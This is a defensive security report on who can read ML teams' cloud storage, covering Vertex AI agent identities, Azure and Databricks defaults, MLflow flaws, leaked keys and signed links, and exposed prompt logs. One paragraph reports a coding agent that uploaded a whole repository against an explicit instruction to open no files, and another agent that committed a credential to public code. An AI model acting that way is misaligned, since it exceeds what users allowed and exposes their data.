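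### Google Cloud: the agent's own identity

Google Cloud groups resources into projects, which are roughly equivalent to AWS accounts. Its Agent Engine, part of the Vertex AI platform, runs AI agents that customers write. *Double Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, examined the service agent, the identity under which these agents ran by default. It could list all the buckets in the customer's project and read every object in them. Code inside an agent could obtain the identity's credentials, which the researchers then used from outside the agent.

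The researchers showed that a faulty or malicious agent could reach everything in the project's storage. They deployed the agent themselves, so they did not show that a stranger could break into one. The credentials' scopes, which set the outer limits on their use, also included Gmail and Google Drive, but Google didn't grant the further permissions needed to read mail or files.

Google responded by documenting more clearly which identities the platform uses, and recommended that customers bring their own service account. An administrator creates an account for one agent, allows it to read only the buckets that the agent needs, and selects it when deploying the agent. The agent's code then runs under that account and no longer has the service agent's access to the whole project. If the insurer has an agent that answers questions about policy terms, that agent's account could be limited to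 reading the bucket of policy documents. The benefit disappears if a team reuses one account for all its agents, because that account needs every permission that any of them needs.

Giving an agent a dedicated account also doesn't determine who can change the agent. In *Double Agent* (January 2026), Shparaga and Hasson of the security company XM Cyber described two ways for people with few permissions to use a Google service agent with many. In the first, someone who could update an existing agent could add code to it and so read the project's buckets and other users' chats with the agent. In the second, which applied when a project ran a Ray cluster on Vertex AI, a person with the platform's read-only Viewer role could open a command line with full control of the cluster's main machine. From there, the person could use a different service agent that could both read and write storage. An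 access review based on role names would have wrongly listed that person as unable to read or change the data.

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team. Project-wide grants make the problem larger. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* explains that they cover all of the platform's resources in the project, so a person given update rights this way can update every agent. Google acknowledges in the same document that its predefined roles often contain more permissions than people need.

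Google Cloud has since introduced a separate identity for each agent on Agent Runtime, the current name of the service that Unit 42 tested, and on several other products. Workloads don't share an agent's identity by default, nobody can impersonate it, and its access tokens work only with a certificate that the agent holds. That should prevent the last step of Unit 42's test, in which the researchers took the credentials elsewhere. Code inside the agent can still read whatever the agent may read, and the people who can edit or instruct the agent remain effective readers.

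An agent deployed earlier may still run under the old service agent, so a reviewer should look up each agent's principal. A replacement agent gets a new principal, even if its name and code are the same, and doesn't inherit its predecessor's grants. An administrator in a hurry may be tempted to get it working again with a grant for the whole project.

### Azure: credentials that a Reader can obtain

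An Azure Machine Learning workspace has a role called Reader, which a team might give to colleagues who only need to look at results. When a datastore uses a stored credential, Microsoft notes, anyone with Reader access to the workspace can access that credential. What the Reader gains depends on its type:

- An account key opens the whole storage account. For a workspace's default account, that means everything in the default datastores.
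- A SAS token opens whatever its creator included in it, until it expires.
- The credentials of a service principal, which is an identity for an application, open everything that the application may read.

The Reader can also copy the credential and use it outside the workspace. Removing her from the workspace won't end that access until someone replaces the key, and storage logs won't show her name because she makes the requests with the credential.

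According to Microsoft, a workspace uses a stored credential, a shared key, for its default storage account unless the team selects identity-based access. With identity-based access, there is no secret to copy. People who browse data in the studio, the workspace's web interface, read it under their own identities, and a training job can run under a managed identity, which Azure maintains for a resource.

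Suppose the insurer's Azure workspace has 12 data scientists and 60 Readers. If the datastore holds an account key, all 72 can read the storage account. If the workspace switches to identity-based access, the 60 Readers lose access unless an administrator separately gives them a role on the storage account. The 12 data scientists keep it, as does anyone else who can start a job under the managed identity.

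To switch, the team must change the workspace's setting and then disable key access on the storage account, because otherwise the old keys continue to work. It must also give each user a storage role, which can bring back over-sharing. Microsoft's instructions assign the roles for the whole storage account, so a person who needs one container gets access to all of them. The instructions include a read-only role for people who only read, but for browsing data in the studio they list a role that can also write and delete. It would be sensible to try the read-only role first. Azure file shares may remain an exception, since Microsoft's list of datastore types gives only stored credentials for them.

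### Databricks: storage open to the whole workspace

Databricks gives older workspaces a shared storage area called the DBFS (Databricks file system) root. According to Databricks, all users of the workspace can access anything stored directly under it, except in a few reserved paths. Teams could also mount other buckets, which then appeared as folders in the same file system.

Databricks' *Recommendations for working with DBFS root* warns that managed tables in the Hive metastore, the older table catalogue, are stored in the DBFS root by default, so some data ends up there without anyone choosing the location. An administrator may have restricted access to such a table in the catalogue while its files are in shared storage.

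According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure Databricks, compute in dedicated mode, which serves a single user or group, has full access to all files in the DBFS root and the mounts. In standard mode, a user needs a special permission to open files directly. A reviewer should therefore count everyone who can start or use dedicated compute as able to read these files, even if the catalogue gives them no access to the table.

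Databricks has deprecated both features. Accounts created after 19 December 2025 don't have them by default, according to Microsoft. In older accounts, an administrator has to switch them off, and workspace administrators can switch them on again. Switching them off can take 20 minutes to take effect, and running clusters keep their access until somebody restarts them. The files stay where they are and become readable again if someone switches the features back on.

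Experiment artifacts need a separate check because Databricks enforces an experiment's permissions on them only if they are in the location that Databricks manages. Some experiments from before MLflow 1.11 keep their artifacts in a folder that every user of the workspace can read (Pavlacka, 2022, *Experiment warning when legacy artifact storage location is used*). MLflow also can't guarantee access control for artifacts in a location that the user chose (Pavlacka, 2022, *Experiment warning when custom artifact storage location is used*). Both of Pavlacka's notes are four years old, but old artifacts stay where they were saved unless someone moves them, so their paths are still worth looking up.

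### MLflow: everyone can read unless someone changes it

The open-source version of MLflow has no login by default, so anyone who can reach the server can use it until an administrator installs and enables one. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* lists READ as the default permission for all users. Even with the login on, every account can therefore see every experiment and registered model unless an administrator changes that default in the configuration file. The first administrator account has a default password published in MLflow's documentation, so a server that still uses it has, in effect, no access control.

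It is also worth testing who can create accounts. MLflow's instructions require an administrator to create them, but the permissions table in the same guide lists no required permission for that request. If an ordinary visitor can register on a server that still has the default permission, everyone who can reach the server effectively has read access.

Flaws in the software have exposed some artifacts to people whom the settings should have kept out. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2657* (2026) describes a flaw in versions up to 3.8.1 that let logged-in users read information from traces, which can hold customers' prompts, without permission on the experiment. CERT Polska's *CVE-2026-33865* (2026) covers a related flaw, CVE-2026-33866, which let people download model artifacts without permission in versions up to 3.10.1.

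The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) lists every version before 3.15.0 as vulnerable, and notes that the US cybersecurity agency had added an MLflow flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The advisory doesn't describe what that flaw exposes, so in a review it is safest to assume that every user of a server running an older version can read everything on it, whatever their permissions.

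Version 3.15.0 also lets MLflow's server issue a signed link when a user downloads an artifact from an S3 bucket in the web interface. The link lasts five minutes by default, but a script that forwards links as it receives them could still let people without an account download the artifacts.

### How common such roles are

The tests above show what a default allowed, but not how many organisations still have it. Aqua calls the practice widespread, but cites only a few AWS services, Ray and some unnamed projects. SentinelOne and Unit 42 each worked in environments they had set up. Shparaga and Hasson open with a figure of 98% of enterprises, but it refers to companies trying out or deploying AI infrastructure, and they give no sample or date. All four companies sell products or services that look for such weaknesses, so they have a reason to describe them as common. Their technical findings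 are better supported, since AWS changed its defaults in response and Google did not dispute the behaviour.

An organisation can produce its own figure in a day or two by exporting the roles in each account, marking those that can read every bucket, and counting how many people can act as each role. The order of work should depend as much on how many people can use a role as on how many buckets it can read. A role that can read every bucket but has two users may be less urgent than a role like `medical-training`, which can read one bucket and has 120 users.

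## Finding the keys, links and public settings that let outsiders in

The count of 120 people who can use `medical-training` is correct only if they all keep their credentials to themselves. Anyone who loses a key, forwards a link or opens a bucket to the public lets people outside the company read the data, and the insurer may never learn who they are.

### How internal access sets the size of a leak

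An outsider who finds a lost credential gets whatever access it allows, so internal permissions largely determine how much an external leak exposes. Suppose someone at the insurer uploads to a public code repository a notebook that contains an access key. If the key carries the usual bucket-wide grant on `claims-ml`, whoever finds it can copy all 3.1 million objects, including customers' questions and model weights. If the key can read only `datasets/claims/`, the finder can copy 4,200 objects. That leak is still bad because those objects contain medical notes, but the insurer knows which data was exposed.

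Over-sharing also makes a leak more likely, because more people hold credentials that could leak. Suppose each of *n* people has a one in a thousand chance of leaking a credential in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 27% for the 310 people with access to `claims-ml` and 0.9% for a team of nine. The one in a thousand is invented, and real leaks aren't independent because people copy each other's notebooks, but the risk clearly rises with the number of readers.

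An access key that belongs to a user works until somebody disables it, which may never happen, whereas the temporary credentials a notebook gets from its execution role usually expire within hours. In August 2026, Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reported on 10,616 AWS keys that had turned up in public over the previous four years. The company, which sells a scanner for leaked credentials, tried them all, and 88% still worked. The median age of the 2,903 keys whose creation date it could look up was five years. AWS had already marked 929 of the working keys as compromised and restricted them, but their owners had left them active. According to Techzine, AWS says that it alerts customers and may quarantine a key, but that replacing the key is the customer's job.

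The 768 keys in the title give full control of a company's AWS account. They make up 94% of the 817 working keys that Truffle Security could link to a business, but the share among all leaked company keys is probably lower. Truffle Security identified owners mainly by looking up the account's contact details. Powerful keys can usually read those details and keys with narrow permissions can't, so the count likely missed narrow company keys. Many of the accounts also looked like abandoned experiments, and the median monthly bill was three cents among those whose key could read it.

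### How a signed link works

Suppose the insurer keeps a copy of run 0412's weights in Azure, and a supplier needs to download them. The insurer can send a signed link, a web address that ends with a series of fields. The fields below follow a sample link to one prefix in *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available*, by a Microsoft employee, despindola (2026).

| Field | Example | What it sets |
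|---|---|---|
| `sr` | `d` | Scope: `b` for one object, `c` for a container, `d` for a prefix |
| `sdd` | `3` | How many levels deep the prefix is; `runs/0412/model` has three |
| `sp` | `rl` | Operations: read and list |
| `se` | `2026-12-08T17:00:00Z` | When the link expires |
| `skoid` | An identifier | Who obtained the signing key |
| `ske` | `2026-12-08T19:00:00Z` | When the signing key expires |
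| `sv` | `2024-11-04` | Which version of Azure's rules applies |
| `sig` | A long string | The signature |

Other fields can set a start time, require an encrypted connection or limit the link to certain network addresses.

The signature protects the rest. The software that creates the link joins the fields into one text and runs it through a keyed hash function:

*sig* = HMAC(*key*, *fields*)

Nobody can calculate the signature without the key, and changing one character of the fields changes it completely. When a request arrives, Azure repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the two signatures match and the request is within the link's limits, Azure returns the object. If a supplier changes `rl` to `rwl` to gain write access, the signature no longer matches.

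Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* describes three kinds of signed link in Azure. They differ mainly in the key used to sign them.

| Kind of link | Signing key | Widest scope for objects | Longest life | How to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account link | The storage account's key | Every container in the account | No fixed limit | Replace the account key |
| Service link | The storage account's key | One container | No fixed limit | Replace the account key, or change the stored policy that the link refers to, if it has one |
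| User delegation link | A temporary key tied to someone's login | One container | 7 days | Reduce the signer's own permissions, or revoke the temporary keys |

The creator of an account link can choose which storage services, resource types and operations it covers, but can't limit it to a particular container or prefix, such as `runs/0412/model`. According to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, a user delegation link grants only what both the link and the signer's own permissions allow, so someone who can read only one container can't use such a link to share another.

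Azure can't list the account links in circulation because the creator's browser or program generates them with the account key, without sending them to Azure. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that this leaves no event in Azure's records and no object for an administrator to find. Azure first receives a link when somebody uses it, and records that use only if logging is on.

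The same design makes it hard to cancel a single link, because Azure keeps the key but no list of valid links. Replacing the key cancels every link it signed, including those that customers and nightly jobs depend on, so people tend to put it off. A service link can avoid this if it refers to a stored access policy, a named set of limits that Azure keeps with the container. Deleting the policy cancels only the links that refer to it, and Microsoft says changes take up to 30 seconds. But a container can have at most five policies, so a team with more than five outside partners will have to have some of them share a policy.

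S3's signed links are narrower. Each one covers one operation on one object and lasts at most seven days, or less if the signer's temporary credentials expire first. AWS keeps no list of them either.

### The link that Microsoft published with its models

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI research division released code and image-recognition models through a GitHub repository called `robust-models-transfer`. The models were stored in Azure, and the repository's instructions included a signed link for downloading them. The link gave full control of the whole storage account, so anyone who had it could read, overwrite or delete every file there.

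The link was due to expire on 5 October 2021. Wiz's timeline shows that the expiry changed the next day to 6 October 2051. Since the signature covers the expiry date, somebody must have created a new link, and could have given it narrower access.

Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link in June 2023 while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. Besides the models, the account held 38 TB of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. Wiz reported the link on 22 June, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later, nearly three years after the first version appeared.

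Write access could have caused more damage than the leak. Wiz describes the models as pickle files, which can run hidden code when loaded. An attacker could have replaced them with altered copies, which people would then have downloaded from a link in Microsoft's own repository. Neither company reported any such replacement.

Microsoft (2023) gave a milder account, describing the exposed data as backups of two former employees' workstation profiles and their Teams messages with colleagues. It said that no customer data was exposed and no other internal services were at risk. It also said that Azure Storage had no vulnerability and that people need to create and handle links properly. Most usefully, it admitted that its own scanner, which regularly rescans all its public repositories, had found this link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive.

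The facts Microsoft and Wiz report are compatible, since conversations with two people can easily include messages from 357 others. But Microsoft blames the leak on a badly made link, while Wiz blames a feature that lets one employee create such a link without any administrator being able to see it. Wiz sells tools for finding these links, but it has the better argument, because the storage account was private and an administrator who checked its settings would have found nothing wrong. Neither company said whether anyone else had used the link before June 2023.

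Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak told The Record that such cases are becoming harder to monitor as AI teams share huge amounts of data (*Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data from employee workstations*). That is plausible, though the same mistake has happened outside AI. Trend Micro found links that granted too much access around the downloads for PC Manager, a Microsoft maintenance program, which could have let attackers replace the program. Microsoft has since fixed the links.

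The research team wanted everyone to have the models, so it didn't need a link that worked like a password. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything shared outside the organisation. The simplest safe way to share files meant to be public is probably to put them in an account that holds nothing else and let anyone read them.

### What Azure has changed since

The detection that Microsoft supplies to GitHub's secret scanning originally flagged links to especially sensitive files, such as private keys. Microsoft has since extended it to also flag links with excessive lifetimes or permissions.

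Azure can also enforce a maximum lifetime for links. In an older version of Microsoft's instructions, an administrator could set only a "recommended upper limit", and Azure logged the links that exceeded it. An administrator can now choose to block those links instead. According to Microsoft, the policy applies to all three kinds of link, but blocking doesn't work for service links with a stored access policy or for user delegation links used through the HDFS endpoint, an interface for big-data tools. A one-week limit with blocking turned on would have stopped the link that ran until 2051 from working.

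User delegation links have also become more useful. In January 2026, *User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues* (ellievail, 2026) announced that they work for those services, where teams had needed links signed with the account key. In February, Microsoft released a preview of links tied to one recipient. *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026) explains that the recipient has to log in before the link will work. If the insurer's supplier forwarded such a link, nobody else could use it. In April, Microsoft added the option to limit a link to one prefix.

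All of these are optional, though. Microsoft says that a storage account accepts requests made with its account key unless the owner turns this off. An employee who can get the key can therefore still create a link like the one from 2020, unless someone has turned off key access or set the policy to block it.

### Live keys in public training data

Keys leak much as links do, when people copy text that contains them. The largest search of this kind so far is Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026), which covered every public dataset on Hugging Face. The 187 million files contained 221,303 different credentials that still worked, across 6,003 datasets.

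The post is dated 1 June 2026, but Ayrey must have written or revised it later, because it mentions recent news about OpenAI and Hugging Face involving stolen keys. This is apparently the intrusion that Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made public on 16 July. The newsletter TLDR IT (2026) listed the post on 3 August. The second half of July is therefore a better guess for its publication. Owners may have disabled some of the keys since then.

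A scanner such as Truffle Security's first looks for text that looks like a credential, then tries it against the service that issued it. This excludes expired keys and made-up examples, so the total is fairly reliable. The total is a poor guide to how much damage the keys could do. Ayrey looked only at metadata, such as the size of a database or bucket, and didn't list objects, open files or read database rows.

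For AWS, the scan narrowed the keys down in stages:

1. 3,343 AWS keys passed an identity check, so they worked.
2. 907 of these could list the buckets in their account, which revealed 8,676 buckets.
3. AWS's size metrics put at least 185 TB in the buckets.
4. For the largest accounts, Ayrey also checked the bucket policies and public-access settings. Buckets set to block all public access held 51.7 TB.

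The last figure is a minimum, and the other 133 TB isn't necessarily public. Bucket names included words such as `customer`, `invoice` and `backup`. But permission to list buckets and see their sizes doesn't include permission to read the objects, and Ayrey didn't test whether the keys could read them. Many probably could, since leaked keys often have broad permissions.

The database results suggest that the number of leaked keys is a poor measure of the problem. The scan found 8,594 working database logins, but many led to tutorials and side projects, and the median MongoDB cluster held only 2.8 MB. One cluster held 617.7 GB, more than a sixth of the 3.5 TB that Ayrey measured across all the databases. Ayrey also mentions a credential with access to 393 GB of personal data on perhaps 3.7% of the world's population, but leaves the details for a later post, so that estimate is hard to judge.

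Some of the credentials give access to artifact stores. Ayrey found 237 Hugging Face tokens that can change models or datasets, and 318 tokens that can upload container images to Docker Hub. Anyone who finds one could replace files that other people download and run, a risk that also applied to the models in Microsoft's storage account.

Most of the affected datasets are copies of public code, according to Truffle Security. Deleting a key from a repository doesn't remove it from datasets that already include the file. Datasets of chatbot conversations can also contain keys. Somebody pasted code containing a Brazilian lending company's working AWS key into a chatbot, and the conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats. Other people then republished the data, leaving about 18 copies of the key. A company's own prompt logs may also contain keys that users pasted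 in, and everyone who can read the logs can use those keys.

Two scans by Truffle Security suggest that the problem isn't limited to Hugging Face. The earlier one found 11,908 working secrets in 400 TB of web pages from Common Crawl, an archive that many language models are trained on. *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (September 2026) reported that half of the working credentials in a collection of 224 million public code repositories had been public for more than 784 days.

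GitHub now tries to stop such leaks with push protection, which blocks an upload if it contains something that looks like a credential. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which recognisable credentials become public. But push protection doesn't recognise the form of 51.8% of the credentials that still work, so an upload that passes the check may still contain a working credential.

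### How strangers find public buckets

Anyone who knows a public bucket's name can access it without a key. An obscure bucket might seem fairly safe because no directory of bucket names exists and there are about 10¹⁰¹ possible names.

Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021), in *Stratosphere*, showed that outsiders can guess bucket names because people choose them much as they choose passwords. Their system collected real names from internet traffic records, search results and public code, then confirmed which buckets existed. It used these names to train five programs to guess more, based on methods for cracking passwords. One program learned templates, such as a random string followed by a hyphen and the word "test", and filled them in with common words. The programs found 599,016 buckets, bringing the total from all sources to 2.1 million at Amazon, Google and Alibaba.

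About 173,000 of the buckets let anyone list their files. Cable and colleagues found signs of sensitive files, such as private keys and database backups, in 10.6% of the public buckets. They judged this by file names alone, so they may have counted some harmless files and would have missed sensitive ones with ordinary names, such as an evaluation set called `test.json`.

Obscure names may have given owners false confidence. Public buckets with sensitive files or unsafe permissions were twice as likely as other public buckets to have hard-to-guess names. When Cable and colleagues told ten organisations about especially serious exposures, six replied and five of the buckets stayed public. They also set up 35 open decoy buckets on each of the three services. Strangers sent requests to the decoys within 24 hours, but AWS took four months to warn the researchers, and the other two providers sent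 no warning.

Those decoys were empty, so they couldn't show what strangers would do with the contents. In 2022, Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues filled 112 decoys with fake client lists, mail backups and login keys and put them on S3 for six months (*Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, 2023). Someone listed the files in the first bucket within 40 minutes. The first download came after 27 days, but by the end, download attempts had come from more than 700 network addresses.

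Buckets named after companies drew the most visitors. The bucket `teslaproduction` alone had visitors from 467 addresses, while buckets with random 16-character names that the team hadn't published averaged about one over six months. Leaving its own name out of its bucket names would help the insurer a little, but it wouldn't protect a public bucket for long, because names also appear in code, error messages and internet traffic.

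In October 2022, Izhikevich and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out whether people who downloaded files from public buckets would use what they found. They named 120 buckets after 60 large American companies and placed a document with the login details for a decoy server in each. Within a month, eight visitors had tried to log in with details from the buckets, making more than 3,000 attempts between them. These attempts to break into a server are stronger evidence of malice than visits to a public bucket, which may be harmless research. AWS sent a warning about two of the 120 buckets after nine days.

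### What blocking public access stops

Both studies took place before the cloud providers tightened their defaults, so their figures are a poor guide to how many new buckets are public today. Since April 2023, AWS has blocked public access on new buckets unless the owner turns the block off. *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts* (Chakraborti, 2023) announced a similar change, which was complete by January 2024. Azure containers were already private by default, but anyone who managed one could make it public. In new accounts, an administrator must first allow public access for the whole account.

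This should prevent many accidents, because a bucket policy that mistakenly allows everyone to read has no effect while the block is on. However, the change does not apply to older storage. D365 Hub's *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts* (2023) reproduces Microsoft's statement that existing accounts keep their settings, and a three-year-old bucket like `claims-ml` may also predate the AWS default.

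The public-access block applies only to anonymous requests. Ayrey measured 51.7 TB in buckets with every public-access block turned on, and the leaked keys still worked. Microsoft's storage account was private, but a signed link opened it. The block doesn't affect a grant to a named outside account either, or a copy that somebody uploads to a public dataset.

It also can't help when another service reads the files and serves them to the public. Anthropic had this problem in March 2026 with the system that stores content for its website, which made every upload public unless someone marked it private. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files were readable without a login, including drafts about a forthcoming model. Anthropic blamed human error and said the material didn't involve customer data or its AI systems, and Nolan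 didn't report any exposed weights. An artifact store that fetches objects under its own identity could expose a private bucket in the same way.

### A checklist for keys, links and public grants

1. List every long-lived key with its age and owner. In AWS, delete any key that belongs to an account's root user, because nobody can limit what it does. Look for users to whom AWS has attached a policy called `AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantine`, which means that AWS has found their key in public. In Google Cloud, list the keys of service accounts, since Ayrey found 8,557 working ones.

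2. Search for keys wherever people and programs copy text: code repositories and their history, notebooks with saved outputs, container images, job logs, prompt logs and datasets. Use a scanner that tests whether each key works, and run it where the keys it finds won't end up in another shared log. Scan a dataset before publishing it, even if the platform does its own scan. Hugging Face has built Truffle Security's scanner into its site.

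3. Treat a key found in public as stolen, and disable it before cleaning up the file. Then work out what it could read by following the search for effective readers in reverse, from the key to the objects.

4. Search the same places for signed links. Azure's contain `sig=`, S3's contain `X-Amz-Signature` and Google Cloud's contain `X-Goog-Signature`. In an Azure link, `skoid` indicates a user delegation link, while `ss` and `srt` together indicate an account link. Start with account links that allow writing or have years left to run. Someone other than the person who created a link should confirm any finding that the team wants to dismiss as a false positive.

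5. Turn on storage logs to find links that the search missed. Wiz notes that Azure's logs show the permissions and signing key of each link in use. Links that nobody has used won't appear, so leave the logs on for long enough to include monthly and quarterly jobs.

6. Limit new links. In Azure, set a maximum lifetime, log violations for a few weeks, then block them. Microsoft recommends an hour or less for a link, which is too short for some large downloads, but few need more than a day or two.

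7. Turn off access with the account key in Azure once the applications that use it have another way in. Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* warns that applications using the key, or links signed with it, will fail at once. Azure file shares need particular care because the web portal reads them with the key by default.

8. Check the public-access block on every account and bucket, starting with the oldest. Turn it on for whole accounts where possible, and move files that are meant to be public to an account of their own. List grants to outside accounts separately, because the block leaves those in place.

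9. Test from outside. On a computer with no company credentials or network access, try to list each bucket and fetch one harmless object whose name is already known. Repeat the test through the experiment tracker, the website's content system and anything else that serves files from the bucket, since each of them may answer a request that the bucket would refuse.

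## Protecting training data and prompt logs

The prompt log for the insurer's claims assistant, a chatbot that answers customers' questions, is stored under `traces/` in the `claims-ml` bucket, and all 310 people with access to the bucket can read it. The log may well be more sensitive than the claims database because it holds whatever people type or paste, which can include kinds of information the database was not designed to hold.

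### What ends up in a prompt log

Chat & Ask AI is a phone app that passes its users' messages to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that a security researcher gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The messages reportedly included requests for help with suicide and discussions of illegal activities. The storage required a login, but 404 Media's *Massive AI chat app leaked millions of users private conversations* explains that the app's settings made it easy for anyone to register as an "authenticated" user and gain access.

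Customers also send documents. WotNot, which builds chatbots for businesses, left 346,381 files in an open Google Cloud bucket, including passports, medical records and CVs. The bucket stayed open for more than two months after the first warning, according to TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online*.

Prompt logs often contain credentials too. International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results* (2026) reported that Claude chats whose public links appeared in search results in July 2026 contained API keys, crypto wallets and CVs. Those users had chosen to share their chats, so private logs probably contain more sensitive material. The software can also add credentials to the logs. Vyro AI's open log server was leaking 116 GB of live user logs that included authentication tokens, according to Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots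 Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (2025).

An AI agent's log can hold more than a chatbot's, because it may record everything the agent's tools return. Some agents also send whole files to their maker. In July 2026, the researcher Cereblab told Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, to reply "OK" and open no files. The agent still uploaded the entire code repository to a Google Cloud Storage bucket, as CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端* (2026) reported. The upload included the repository's history, which contained keys deleted months earlier. SpaceXAI then switched off these uploads for everyone.

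### The path of one log entry

Suppose a customer asks the claims assistant why the insurer refused to pay for her back operation, and pastes in a letter from her doctor. The assistant looks up her claim with a tool that returns the whole record, including medical notes, because the tool's developer found that easier than choosing fields. The application then saves the question, the letter, the record and the answer as one log entry.

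An analyst studying refused claims exports a month of log entries to a reporting workspace. Later, the model team picks 40,000 conversations for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of the work it should do. The team sends some of these conversations to a labelling vendor, whose workers grade the answers. The figures are invented.

| Step | Where the entry is | People who can read it there | New people | Total so far |
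|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Application | The assistant's monitoring screen | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Log bucket | `traces/` in `claims-ml` | 310 | 296 | 310 |
| Analyst's copy | A table in the reporting workspace | 95 | 60 | 370 |
| Fine-tuning set | `datasets/assistant/` in `claims-ml`, and a copy for each run | 310 | 0 | 370 |
| Labelling vendor | The vendor's own storage | 145 | 145 | 515 |

The insurer hides medical notes from its claims handlers in the database and protects scanned reports with an explicit deny on `claims-medical`. Neither rule applies to the log entry, which contains both kinds of text. The fine-tuning set doesn't let anyone else read the data, but it creates more copies that the insurer will have to find if the customer asks it to delete her data.

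Together AI, which runs models for other companies, leaked customer prompts from a copy much like the analyst's. To test its software, it had collected samples of customers' prompts to three models, mostly on four days in June and July 2026. It kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face that its customers could not have known about. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's coding agents then committed a credential for that repository to public code. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider who downloaded the samples then tested the secrets in them. Together disclosed the leak on 21 November.

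### Copies at the model provider

The table leaves out the company that runs the model because the insurer can't count the readers there. There may be several such companies, called inference providers, because aggregators such as OpenRouter forward requests to many of them.

To find out what happens to prompts along the way, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web address and a fake AWS key for an empty account, so any use of the key would reveal which prompt someone had read. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported three breaches at providers and ignored privacy settings.

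*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the findings, reports that all three providers learned of the breach from the researchers. At one of them, an intruder took every request the researchers had sent during several short periods, and someone tried some of the keys within hours. Dragos also found a marketplace that gives each request to the cheapest seller. The sellers, who seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, could read and keep customers' prompts just by turning on request logs.

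Many providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and answers routinely after processing. ZDR should leave a later intruder with fewer old prompts to take, but it can't protect a request from someone who is already on the server. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder who broke into one of its inference servers could have watched requests as the server processed them, even those in confidential mode. At the other two breached providers, some of the stolen requests had ZDR turned on.

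Security tools can also make copies that a ZDR promise doesn't seem to allow. MiniMax said that its monitoring system had saved web addresses from forwarded requests in a security log and automatically visited some of them, including addresses from requests marked ZDR. It turned this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the addresses. If a prompt contained a signed link, visiting it could have downloaded the file.

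OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It doesn't name the providers, so they may not be the three that Dragos found.

A customer's data can also leak from a supplier several companies removed from her. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that an incident at the provider Fireworks AI exposed some of people's chats with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking application.

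### The 302.ai exposure

302.ai is another intermediary, which gives its customers access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported that anyone could read one of the company's Azure storage buckets. It held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 TB. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) gives the contents:

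- Images took up nearly 9 TB, videos 7.7 TB and audio 5.6 TB.
- More than 144,000 chat logs, stored as JSON files, contained the user's prompts and the assistant's replies, with the model, time and cost. Some included dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves.
- More than 26,000 ZIP files held summaries of conversations, inputs and outputs, and the files that people had attached.
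- Other documents concerned research on developing language models, or appeared to be material that people had uploaded for private analysis.

The chat logs made up less than 1% of the files. Images, videos and audio took up about 98% of the storage, leaving roughly 0.4 TB for the chat logs, ZIP files and documents combined. As in the insurer's bucket, a review that started with the largest data would have reached the conversations last.

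Some of those conversations came from the customer-support chatbot of a prominent sex doll maker, which Cybernews didn't name. Probably few of the customers who used it had heard of 302.ai. The manufacturer could have had excellent controls on its own storage and still exposed these customers' conversations.

302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably an accident and found no evidence that malicious outsiders had accessed or downloaded the files. This is weak reassurance because an outside researcher normally can't see who has read a bucket. Only the owner could check, and only if it had turned on storage logging. The exposure doesn't mean that anyone broke into the companies whose models 302.ai resells.

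Press accounts differ slightly on the number of files exposed. Fadilpašić (2026) gives the higher figure in the headline, *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, while Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, gives the same figure as Tech Times UK.

Strangers sometimes publish the data they take from such companies. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), a hacker released more than 34 million lines of conversations, reportedly from the aggregator OmniGPT, on a hacking forum in February 2025.

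### Collecting less

The easiest way to protect prompts and responses is not to log them. For most requests, a short record of the time, the model, the cost and any error is enough to keep an application running. But without the full text, engineers can't see why the assistant gave a wrong answer, and investigators can't see what an intruder did.

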